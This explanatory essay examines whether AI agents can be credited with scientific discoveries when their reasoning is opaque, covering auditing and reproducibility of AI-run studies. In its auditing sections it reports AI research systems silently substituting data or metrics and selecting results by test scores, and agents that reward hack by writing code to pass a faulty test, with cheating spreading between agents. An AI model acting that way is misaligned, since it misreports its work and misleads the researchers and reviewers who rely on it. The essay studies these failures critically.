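# Can AI agents be credited with a scientific discovery when the source of their ideas cannot be inspected?

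## What does it mean to say that an AI made a discovery?

A scientific discovery is a finding about the world that nobody had established before, and the word also covers the work that leads to it. For most of the history of science, the discoverers were people, and any computers they used counted as instruments, like telescopes. That description fits less well now that researchers hand whole studies to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on a huge body of text to produce text) that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as code, databases and search.

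The Tokyo company Sakana AI released an early system of this kind, The AI Scientist, in August 2024. It searched the literature, proposed a hypothesis, wrote and ran the code for an experiment, and drafted the paper. *A Brief History of AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) puts the cost of the paper at about fifteen dollars and lists its faults, including shallow experiments and invented results. Two years later, the output can be much better. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, from August 2026, describes how two of the company's Claude models designed binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target, as many drugs do. When each model worked on all the targets together in a 48-hour session, 26.7% of one model's designs and 22.6% of the other's bound to their targets. Giving the better model one target at a time raised its success rate to 35.1%. Protein designers today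 typically get 10 to 15%.

People can check the designs and laboratory measurements in a study like this, but they usually cannot follow the computation inside the model that led to those proteins rather than others. Whether that matters depends on what someone is claiming when they say the AI made the discovery.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The AI discovered X" combines three claims: that X is true and well supported, that X is new, and that the AI deserves the credit, meaning that the success is due to its contribution and not only to the people who built or used it.

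Philosophers had distinguished truth from novelty before language models made AI discovery an urgent question. In *The Change-Driver Account of Scientific Discovery*, Duerr and Mills (2023) review Robert Hudson's four conditions for discovering an object. The discoverer needs a description good enough to identify the object and a material demonstration that something fits the description. The object must also really be what the discoverer takes it to be, and it must be new to the relevant community, so its novelty depends on which community one has in mind. Duerr and Mills ask whether an AI is only a tool or might be a discoverer in its own right, and leave the question open. Philosophers still disagree about who counts as a discoverer even when everyone involved is human.

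Opacity, the condition of a process whose relevant steps a person cannot follow or check, could undermine any one of these claims without affecting the others. For example, a good laboratory test can settle whether a protein that a model proposed binds to its target, even if nobody can inspect how the model came to propose it. But if the model's training data contained a nearly identical protein, the binder isn't new, and opacity makes it hard to tell whether the model invented it or recalled it. If the decisive hint came from the user's instructions, the binder may be both real and new, but much of the credit belongs to the user. Opacity can also undermine only the claim that a result is true. If the only evidence for the result is a simulation that an agent wrote and ran, and nobody can check the simulation, then the result lacks support even if the idea was original and entirely the agent's.

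### Discovery and justification

Part of the confusion comes from the word "discovery". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* defines it as "the process or product of successful scientific inquiry". The product is the finding, such as a new planet, a law, or a binder. The process is whatever people or machines did to arrive at it. Writers differ widely on what the process includes, from just the moment of insight to the entire inquiry, including tests.

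In 1840, William Whewell described discovery broadly, as a process that begins with a "happy thought" whose origin nobody can trace. The investigator then has to bind the known facts together under the new idea, sharpening both along the way, and verify the result by explaining the data and predicting new phenomena. Thomas Kuhn later used oxygen to show how hard it can be to say when a discovery happened and who made it. Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley each isolated the gas, Antoine Lavoisier presented the oxygen theory of combustion in 1777, and even he did not regard oxygen as a chemical element. Kuhn concluded that no single one of these steps was the act of discovery. The product is clear enough in hindsight, but credit depends on the process, which makes it hard to assign whether or not computers are involved.

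Twentieth-century philosophers made Whewell's separation of the idea from its verification much sharper. The context of discovery is how an idea came about, and the context of justification is the tests and arguments that support it. Philosophers usually associate these terms with Hans Reichenbach's work of 1938, though Karl Popper had argued for a similar division in 1934. Popper held that how a new idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but is "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge". He wanted to know whether anyone could test a statement and how it fared when tested.

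Reichenbach thought philosophers should describe scientific knowledge as well as judge it, by reconstructing scientists' thinking in a form that logic can analyse. On this view, a justification is a tidied argument rather than a record of what went through the scientist's head. Most philosophers also don't take the distinction between discovery and justification to mean that scientists finish forming ideas before they begin testing them.

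*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) applies the distinction to AI. It argues that people must be able to trace a claim through a chain of evidence, but do not need to be able to interpret the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. This standard seems right for judging whether X is true, at least where the evidence is independent of the model. It does not settle whether X is new or whether the AI deserves the credit, because both depend on where the idea came from.

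### What opacity means

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) gives the most useful definition of opacity. It calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that bears on knowledge of its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of these elements.

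Under this definition, opacity is relative to a person and a time. A program may be opaque to its user but not to its programmer, and it may become less opaque after more research. A process is opaque to someone only if they are missing a relevant detail. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs and another finds too trivial to state. Language models are plainly opaque in the weaker sense today, but it is harder to say whether they are essentially opaque. The answer depends partly on interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations.

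Humphreys was worried about simulations whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce. This opacity belongs to the context of justification, because the simulation's output serves as evidence. The opacity of idea generation belongs to the context of discovery, because it concerns how a person or model arrives at a hypothesis before anyone tests it. An AI-run study can have both kinds of opacity, and an argument for accepting one doesn't necessarily justify accepting the other.

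### The stages of an AI-run study

A study run by an AI agent goes through roughly the same stages as any other: setting a question, forming a hypothesis, writing code or a simulation, running the test, interpreting the results and reporting them. Most stages leave records, which in a well-kept study include files, logs and a transcript (the text of what the agent read, wrote and did in a session).

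| Stage | What leaves a record | What leaves little or none |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The user's instructions; any search the agent ran | Why this question seemed worth asking |
| Hypothesis | The wording, with any reasoning the model wrote out | The computation behind it; options that never became text |
| Code or simulation | The program, its settings, its output | Why the agent chose those settings, unless it wrote that down |
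| Test | Measurements, instrument logs | Very little, if the laboratory keeps good records |
| Interpretation | The analysis code and the written argument | What made the model favour one reading of the data |
| Report | Drafts and the finished paper | Why some results went in and others stayed out |

The binder study shows how people and machines can share these stages. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, the models began from a long prompt, and two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, produced and tested the proteins. Staff at these firms could provide physical evidence about the models' designs without knowing how the models arrived at them. Humphreys would call this a "hybrid scenario", in which machines do part of the science and people still have to make sense of it, as opposed to a fully automated one.

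When an AI agent picks a statistical test or discards an outlier, nobody can see the source of that choice, just as nobody can see the source of its hypothesis. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) warns against assuming that AI makes the discoveries and researchers justify them afterwards, because AI systems now contribute at every step from idea to test. Some of the later choices appear in the transcript. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) introduces a method that maps an agent's written reasoning as a graph of operations, which evaluators can check for untested hypotheses, ignored evidence and unresolved contradictions. Readers can catch a good deal of bad science this way, but the graph is built from what the model wrote, so it reveals little about where the model's choices came from.

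### Programs that left their reasons behind

Computers had been producing scientific hypotheses for decades before language models. The DENDRAL project began at Stanford in 1965, when the geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested to the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum that a program might work out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry, a technique that breaks molecules into fragments and sorts the fragments by mass. Lederberg wanted to identify compounds on Mars. In *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) describe a cycle of planning, generating and testing. One program derived constraints from the data, another listed every structure that the constraints allowed, and a third predicted each candidate's spectrum for comparison with the real one. The BACON programs searched for general laws. *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981)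 reported that BACON.4 had recovered laws including Kepler's third law, the ideal gas law and Ohm's law from tables of numbers. These laws were long known, and the programmers had already done some of the hard part, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such a program could not determine which data were relevant or what form of law to look for.

The robot scientist Adam, which Ross King's team at Aberystwyth University presented in 2009, also carried out its own laboratory experiments. Adam looked for the genes behind yeast's "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believed yeast had but could not link to a gene. It formed hypotheses, designed growth experiments to test them, ran the experiments with robot arms and incubators, and analysed the results. Of 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, 12 with no earlier evidence passed the team's statistical test, and the researchers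 confirmed three of Adam's conclusions by hand. Six others were sound but not new, because they already had strong support in literature that Adam's incomplete database had missed. People also contributed a lot to the work. According to the University of Cambridge, its researchers Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir helped build the logical model of yeast metabolism that Adam used as background knowledge, and designed the basic format of the experiments.

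We can mostly tell how these systems reached their hypotheses, because people wrote the rules for generating them. BACON.4's derivation of Kepler's third law, for example, is short enough to follow in full. The program receives each planet's distance from the Sun, D (with the Earth's distance as 1), and the time it takes to complete an orbit, P (in days). It computes the ratio of two quantities if they rise together, and their product if one rises while the other falls. When a computed quantity is the same for every planet, the program has found a law.

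| Planet | D | P | D/P (×10³) | D²/P (×10³) | D³/P² (×10⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 87.96 | 4.401 | 1.704 | 7.50 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 365.26 | 2.738 | 2.738 | 7.50 |
| Jupiter | 5.209 | 4,340.49 | 1.200 | 6.250 | 7.50 |
| Saturn | 9.543 | 10,765.27 | 0.887 | 8.460 | 7.50 |

A planet's distance D and period P rise together, so BACON.4 forms the ratio D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period, as Kepler found. Anyone can explain why the program proposed this law by pointing to the rule it applied at each step.

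With DENDRAL, a chemist could also ask why the program had left a structure out. Lindsay and colleagues reproduce a session in which a chemist enters the formula C₁₂H₁₄O and a list of constraints, such as no methyl groups and no rings of three or four atoms, and the program lists 47 possible structures. Its generator was provably complete, so a structure could be missing only if it broke a stated constraint. Adam's record was similar but larger, with more than 10,000 linked units connecting the experiment's reasoning to some 6.6 million measurements. Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"* includes a version for one enzyme that readers can click through.

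The programs that offered this clarity could reach only a narrow range of hypotheses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that a system can reach only the hypotheses its language can express, so a program that can vary only numerical parameters can discover only parameter settings. BACON.4 could combine columns of a table, and DENDRAL could arrange atoms and bonds. A language model can propose anything that people can put into words or code, which is a large part of its appeal.

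It does so without any rule comparable to BACON's. The model turns the text so far into numbers and uses many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for each possible next word fragment. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. The arithmetic depends on billions of weights, numbers that training adjusted gradually and that no programmer chose. Engineers with access to the model could save every calculation, but a complete log would not be an explanation. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem: if a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water, you would still have to find the turbulence and the temperature in a mountain of tape.

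One can also ask the model for its reasons, and it will usually produce some. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) describes the sceptics' complaint that a model cannot report the process behind its conclusion, so nothing it offers counts as its actual reasoning. That may be too strong, since a written derivation can be sound and a reader can check it line by line. But the model generates its account of where an idea came from the same way it generated the idea, and a reader cannot tell from the account alone whether it is accurate.

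## What can outsiders check in an AI-run study, and what stays hidden?

Readers who can't rely on a model's account of its own reasoning can still look at what the agent did. How much they see depends on what the people who ran the study release. For example, Anthropic announced a search for new enzymes in September 2026, and different parts of the company's claim rest on different kinds of record.

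### The search for reverse transcriptases

A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction in cells. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists use them for tasks such as copying RNA and editing genomes. To find new ones, biologists search huge databases of genetic sequences with programs that sort the sequences by features chosen in advance. These programs miss oddities that those features don't cover, and experts can't look through billions of sequences to find them. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues tested whether language models could examine some of the sequences instead.

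The team, all Anthropic employees, wrote a single research brief asking Claude to look for new kinds of reverse transcriptase in a database that sorts similar proteins into 1.9 billion clusters. Agents running a model called Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026). One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. They used 949 sessions and 215.6 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), or roughly a long novel's worth of text per session. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of candidate partners for them, and filed 19 reports for people to review.

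The study's main result began with a side investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The agent had the DNA as a string of letters, so it presumably noticed the repetition as it read, before it ran any program to look for repeats.

Before it filed a report, the agent counted the repeats, looked for known systems with a similar pattern, and searched the scientific literature. The count could have shown that the pattern wasn't really there, the comparison that it belonged to a known system, and the literature search that someone had already described it. But the search could only find published work. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), a researcher in Copenhagen has since said that his unpublished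 doctoral work describes the same finding.

The team calls the find ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene next to it, and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats in units of about 200 DNA letters. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, an array stores the short sequences that guide an enzyme to its target. But ART arrays lack the *cas* genes found near CRISPR arrays.

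People did the laboratory work. Anthropic's scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, up to 8% of the phage's RNA came from the array fifteen minutes after infection. This suggests that the repeats have a function, but nobody knows what it is. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs.

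The evidence is stronger for some claims than for others. Anyone with the sequences can confirm that the repeats exist. Laboratory tests and earlier data both support the claim that the phage copies them into RNA. The word "system" also implies that the enzyme, the partner and the array work together, but the evidence for that is still mostly that they sit side by side and that the array is active.

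### Levels of access

An audit is an inspection of a study's recorded procedure, and how much an auditor can check depends on the material they can access. For an AI-run study, that material can range from the finished paper to the model's weights.

| What outsiders have | Errors they can catch | What they still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | Conclusions that go beyond the reported evidence; numbers that don't agree; missing controls | Whether the work went as described |
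| Data and code | Bugs; faulty data; results that don't follow from the data | Attempts that the agent dropped |
| Logs of every attempt | Selective reporting; a change of test after a bad result | Why the agent changed course |
| Transcripts | Hints from users; broken instructions; warnings that the agent ignored; sources that it read but didn't cite | The computation behind each choice |
| Model weights | False accounts by the model of how it reached an answer, if interpretability methods are good enough | The texts that the model learned from |

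A careful reader can check a lot from the paper alone. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a "Claude-led discovery" of an enzyme that might become a new way to edit genes, but anyone who reads the preprint can see that the team hasn't yet shown that the enzyme works at all.

With the data and code, a biologist can count the repeats using an ordinary program unconnected to Claude. This is a stronger check than rerunning the agents' code, which could repeat the agents' mistakes.

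Logs of every attempt matter because an agent that tries enough ideas will find something striking by luck. Suppose a statistical test gives a false positive 5% of the time, and an agent runs it on 20 unrelated ideas that are all wrong. The chance that at least one of them passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent writes up only the idea that passed and saves only the final version of the code, both the paper and the code will look as if it ran a single successful test.

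Luck is a minor concern for the ART repeats themselves, since a 200-letter unit doesn't recur many times in a row by accident. It matters more for Yoon and colleagues' broader conclusion that language models can detect anomalies and start biological discoveries on their own. To judge that conclusion, a reader would need to know what the other 18 reports contained and whether any of them led to a finding. The reader would also want to know how many anomalies the agents missed. No log lists those, so someone would have to survey the same sequences independently to find them.

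Transcripts are the main evidence for claims about how the search went. The team relies on them to argue that Claude found ART by reading the DNA directly. A transcript preserves the order of events, so a reader could check whether the agent opened a paper about similar arrays just before it "saw" one.

A reader could also look for human help. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits its scientists with "only high-level direction". Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, was less impressed. Recul quotes his view that such agents are "really good at grunt work" when experts direct them, and reports his point that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The wording of the research brief would help settle how much the experts contributed. A brief simply to find new reverse transcriptases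 would support Anthropic's description, but if it included instructions to examine the non-coding DNA around each enzyme, the experts had already helped the agents notice the repeats.

A few quoted lines can't settle such questions, because the company chose which lines to quote. Few referees will read the complete transcripts, which are as long as 949 long novels. Much of that text is probably the same files and search results repeated, so an auditor could search it for particular events and read a random sample of the rest. This would work well for checking whether the agent opened a particular paper, but badly for checking whether it overlooked something important.

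An outside team that could run the model might give it the same DNA with the repeats scrambled, to see whether it still reported a pattern. A team that also had the model's weights could study the computation itself, as Anthropic's researchers did when they traced how Mythos 5 noticed the pattern to particular signals inside the model. But Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, so outsiders have to take that part of the paper largely on trust.

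### How much an audit catches

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much logs and transcripts help outsiders check an AI-run study. They ran experiments on two open-source systems that take a machine-learning study from a prompt to a finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, a successor to the early Sakana AI system. They looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks (shared test problems), letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics (the measures of success), and reporting only the experiments that came out well.

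The researchers invented a task for these experiments because the models might have seen the answers to an existing one during training. Each item is a string of symbols, each with a shape and a colour, and a hidden rule determines whether the right label for the string is "accept" or "reject". The rule combines several conditions, such as having exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The AI system has to devise a method that learns to label new strings correctly.

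To test how the systems choose benchmarks, the researchers offered them 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. They gave each dataset a random five-letter name, shuffled the order, listed the best existing score on each, and asked each system to pick four. The systems tended to pick either datasets with high existing scores, which were the easier ones, or the first few on the list. They don't seem to have been deliberately cherry-picking, since they avoided the datasets on which their own methods did well.

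The researchers tested for leaked data by flipping a share of the labels at random, 20% in one version and 30% in another. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a method that has learned the rule perfectly will still score only about 80%, so a much higher score means the method had access to the test labels. Neither system looked at the test labels, but both sometimes made up their own datasets or used only part of the data they had, and left this out of the paper. A reader could not tell that the reported score came from different data.

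The systems didn't seem to misuse metrics deliberately either, but their choices were often arbitrary. The order of the metrics in the instructions affected which one a system used, and systems sometimes replaced the metric the user had asked for.

The clearest failure was in how the systems chose which results to report. Machine-learning researchers usually split their data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of a method, and a test set saved for the final measurement. Both systems selected experiments using an internal score based partly on the test results, so they favoured experiments with strong test scores even when the training or validation results were weak. This inflates the reported performance in the same way as running 20 statistical tests and publishing only the one that succeeded by chance.

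Luo and colleagues then measured how well a language model acting as an auditor could tell whether a study had these faults. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, about as good as tossing a coin, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Its F1 score, which falls when an auditor misses faults or raises false alarms, rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

Language models have improved a great deal since 2025, so a current auditor would probably beat 74%. Auditing from the paper alone probably can't get much better, because if an agent runs 20 experiments and describes one, the text contains no trace of the other 19. Agents have improved too, and newer systems may make different mistakes or ones that are harder to spot.

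These figures also come from machine learning, where a study consists almost entirely of code and data. In the enzyme search, some of the evidence came from a laboratory, so an auditor would need the laboratory's records as well as the agents' logs.

The researchers recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research and audit them. Reviewers now mostly judge the finished paper, and several AI-generated papers have passed peer review at machine-learning venues.

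### Linking each statement to its evidence

Even a complete log is of little use if readers can't find the part that bears on a given claim. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) designed Kosmos to address this problem. A user gives it a dataset and an open-ended goal, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, reading papers and forming hypotheses. An average run involves about 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final report links to the code or literature that supports it, so readers can go directly to the relevant analysis.

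The links made it practical to measure the reports' accuracy. Independent scientists examined 102 statements and judged 79.4% accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature, but only 57.9% for those that combined several pieces of evidence into an interpretation.

That last figure is the most worrying, because interpretations are usually what people mean by a discovery. A reader can rerun an analysis or look up a cited paper and usually get a clear answer. But an interpretation might cite three sound results and still draw the wrong conclusion, and checking those results would not reveal the error. Errors also accumulate. If a conclusion depends on three statements that each have a 79.4% chance of being accurate, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are accurate is 0.794³, or about 50%.

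Kosmos makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't make them rare. Someone who knows the field still has to follow the links and judge whether the conclusion holds up.

### Agents that check other agents

Experts have limited time to check a study, so some of the checking may be left to other agents. The enzyme search, for example, paired each working agent with a reviewer agent. These reviewers can read far more than people can, and they probably catch many ordinary mistakes, but agents that work together can also pick up each other's bad habits.

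In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests used to check their code was faulty. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail that test or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file. Before submitting, an agent could open the file to see its teammates' code from the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. In the first round, when the file was empty and agents had no example to copy, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated.

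A further experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the teams' instructions, to the effect that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. When Vaid gave this sentence and an empty file to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, though the rule against cheating hadn't changed. The sentence seems to have led many agents to treat passing the tests as the real goal.

Cheating spread from agent to agent. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and marking the cheat as rejected did little to stop them. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

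The agents in these experiments were writing code, so Vaid's results don't directly show that a reviewing agent would approve another agent's cheating, but they do give reason for concern. A reviewer that works from the same instructions as the agent it is checking, and reads the same record of accepted work, may come to share that agent's standards. If both run on the same model, they may also miss the same problems. It seems safer to use a different model with separate instructions and no access to the team's record of past approvals, and to have people check a sample of its verdicts.

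The experiments also show why the agents' instructions should be published along with the code. Anyone who read the code closely could see that an agent had cheated, but to learn why so many did, Vaid had to compare groups of agents whose instructions differed by one sentence. A transcript would have included that sentence, but a reader would have had little reason to suspect it was the cause.

### A record of decisions

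Journals currently ask for much less than any of this. They typically want researchers to disclose that they used AI, which doesn't tell readers which choices the AI shaped. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, a proposal that *PLOS Biology* published in December, Trattner (2026) argues that researchers should also keep a short record of those choices as they work, so that others can check them. Trattner is particularly concerned that AI systems now help researchers decide what to study, a choice that methods sections seldom explain.

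For the enzyme search, such a record might fit on a page. It could show that people chose reverse transcriptases and the database, that an agent decided to follow the side path, that a reviewing agent approved the result, and that people then picked ART for laboratory tests. Readers would learn more about who contributed what from this record than from the phrase "autonomously discovered". An auditor could also use it to decide which of the 949 sessions to open first.

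It is important to keep the record during the work because people tidy up their reasoning afterwards, which makes it hard to tell whether the researcher or the AI first suggested the idea. A note written the same day is harder to adjust to fit the result, especially if someone else can verify its date.

A decision record can contain only the decisions someone noticed. If a researcher asks an agent for promising topics and gets five, the researcher can record which one they chose, but not the topics the agent never offered. An agent's summary of the literature may also steer people towards a question without their realising it, and they will then honestly record the question as their own. When an agent keeps the record, its stated reasons are as hard to check as any other account a model gives of itself.

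## Does rerunning the code reproduce the discovery?

An outsider who has a study's code and data can run the study again. This can mean three different things, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

| What someone repeats | For the ART enzymes | What a success supports |
|---|---|---|
| The same code on the same data | Run the agents' repeat-counting program on the same DNA | The reported numbers came from the reported procedure |
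| The test, with new data or newly written code | Infect a fresh culture and look for the array's RNA | The claim is true |
| The agents' search | Give the same model the same brief and database | The model can find such things without rare luck or hidden help |

Researchers call the first of these reproducibility and usually call a test with new data replicability. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* adds robustness, which means testing the same question on the same data with a different analysis. None of these terms covers rerunning the agents, which didn't need a name when people did the searching.

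Failures also have different implications. If the repeat-counting program crashes, we learn nothing about the enzymes. If fresh cultures contain none of the RNA, the claim that the array is active becomes doubtful. If the agents miss ART the second time, the repeats are still in the DNA.

### How often published code still runs

Old code usually fails when rerun. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, tested the notebooks that accompany papers in PubMed Central, a large library of biomedical articles. A Jupyter notebook holds code, explanations and output in one file, which should make it easy to rerun. The researchers found 27,271 notebooks, of which 15,817 were in the language Python and listed the software packages they needed. They could install all the listed packages for 10,388. Of those, 1,203 ran without errors,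 including 879 that gave the same results as the original.

Only 8.5% of the notebooks the study tried to run reproduced the original results. Among those that ran to the end, 73% did, so the main obstacle was changed or missing software rather than wrong answers. The procedure was fully automatic, and a person willing to spend an afternoon on each notebook would have gotten many more to run.

One remedy is a container, which bundles a program with the software it needs. In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) built containers for 443 of the notebooks and fixed two thirds of the earlier failures caused by missing or incompatible packages. But 53.7% of the notebooks still matched their original output poorly, mostly because they crashed for other reasons or used random numbers.

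Results are better when people do the work, provided they can get the data. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 papers and found shared data for only 24%. Of the 143 papers that could be tested, 53.6% reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately. A companion study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), collected new evidence on 274 claims and found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 55.1%. The samples differ, so we can't subtract one figure from the other, but many published claims fail to replicate for reasons that rerunning the code would not reveal.

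### How well agents reproduce papers

Agents now do much of this work themselves, and do it well when they have everything they need. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents 221 tasks from 54 papers. Except for ten tasks that lacked data or code, they kept only results that had come out the same three times when people ran the code. Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and reproduced 78% of the papers in full, while OpenAI's Codex got 62.1% of the tasks right and reproduced 35.8% of the papers. Newer models have since overtaken the ones both agents used.

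When Claude Code attempted the ten impossible tasks without the published paper, it correctly reported every time that it could not reproduce the result. When the researchers also gave it the paper, its accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3%, because it tended to take the expected number from the text. Ten tasks is a small sample, and across all 221 tasks, having the paper raised Claude Code's accuracy slightly, to 94.5%, and Codex's to 65.4%. But if the rerun is meant to be an independent check, the agent probably shouldn't see the published result first.

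Agents do worse when they have to rebuild part of the study. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce one central result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights. Its success rate fell to 27% when it had to train the model itself, and to 15% when it had to write the code from the paper's description. The researchers didn't test the strongest public models, so these figures probably understate what agents can do. In failed attempts, agents stopped after using an average of only 29% of their computing budget.

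Failed reproductions are partly the fault of the papers. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 papers with their code. The agent found the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of the papers. Human researchers checked 120 of the problems it reported and judged 1.7% of those reports incorrect.

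Still, one agent's verdict shouldn't settle the matter. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a reproduction event where participants used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 conference papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the papers.

### Exactly reproducible and wrong

A program that makes a mistake will usually make the same mistake next time. Consider a simulation of a drug leaving the bloodstream. It starts with 100 mg and assumes that the body removes the drug at a rate proportional to the amount left:

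dx/dt = −kx, with k = 1 per hour

The exact solution is x = 100e^(−t), which leaves 13.5 mg after two hours. But simulations usually move forward in steps, and this one uses half-hour steps. At each step it calculates the current rate of loss and applies it for the whole half hour, which removes half the remaining drug. The amount falls from 100 mg to 50, 25, 12.5 and finally 6.25 mg. That is less than half the correct figure, and anyone who reruns the program will get the same result.

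This is a numerical error, meaning that the equation is right and the code does what the programmer intended, but the method of calculation is too crude. Shortening the steps to a hundredth of an hour exposes the error, because the answer changes to 13.4 mg.

Making the steps shorter does not correct a coding error. If the programmer types 0.1 for k by mistake, the program still reports about 82 mg. Someone who writes their own program from the equation will probably get 13.5 mg, and the two can then look for the reason their results differ.

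The equation itself may also be a bad model of the world. The body removes many drugs roughly as this equation describes, but it removes alcohol at a nearly constant rate over much of the usual range of concentrations, because the enzymes that break it down are already working at capacity. If the drug is alcohol, two people can independently write programs that solve the equation correctly and get the same wrong answer. They would have to measure the alcohol in someone's blood to discover the error. An independently written simulation therefore tests less than new data does, and it tests very little if both programmers took their assumptions from the same textbook or the same language model wrote both programs.

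Real analyses can also be exactly reproducible and very fragile. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model remove small amounts of data from 1,908 economics articles and recalculate the estimates. In 963 of them, removing a single unit of data changed some reported estimate by more than 100%. That is less serious than it sounds, since an estimate close to zero can double without the change being important. But rerunning the original code would not have shown which conclusions depended on a single unit of data.

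Agents are getting much better at finding mistakes that are visible in a paper. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026), the best models' detection rate for errors in policy research rose from around 30% to 99% in about eighteen months. A false assumption about the world is harder to find, because the evidence against it may not exist until someone runs an experiment. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution can cost almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

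Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. He picked two candidates, and DeepMind's agent Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, and two of the agent's blocked the scarring. We can accept that those two drugs worked in those cells without rerunning Co-Scientist. But the tests don't settle whether the agent chooses drugs better than an expert, because if two of the five drugs work and the choices are random, both will be among the agent's three 30% of the time.

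### Trusting a process for its record

Most people can't check how a thermometer works, but they trust it because thermometers of that kind have been right before. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2019) defends a similar view of computer simulations, called computational reliabilism. It is a version of process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On this view, a scientist can be justified in believing a reliable simulation's output without being able to follow every step that led to it.

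Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability, so the view doesn't require blind trust. Scientists can verify that the program solves its equations properly and check its output against real-world data. They can test whether the result holds when the assumptions change. They can also look at the record of earlier simulations of the same kind, including the failures, and draw on expert knowledge of the subject and the methods. Trying a shorter step would show that the drug simulation doesn't solve its equations properly.

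Durán (2025) has since extended the view to machine learning. He argues that justification can come from external evidence that the algorithm is reliable, whereas those who demand transparency look for justification inside the algorithm. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) explains that the view is attractive because it seems to solve the problem of opacity, or at least avoid it.

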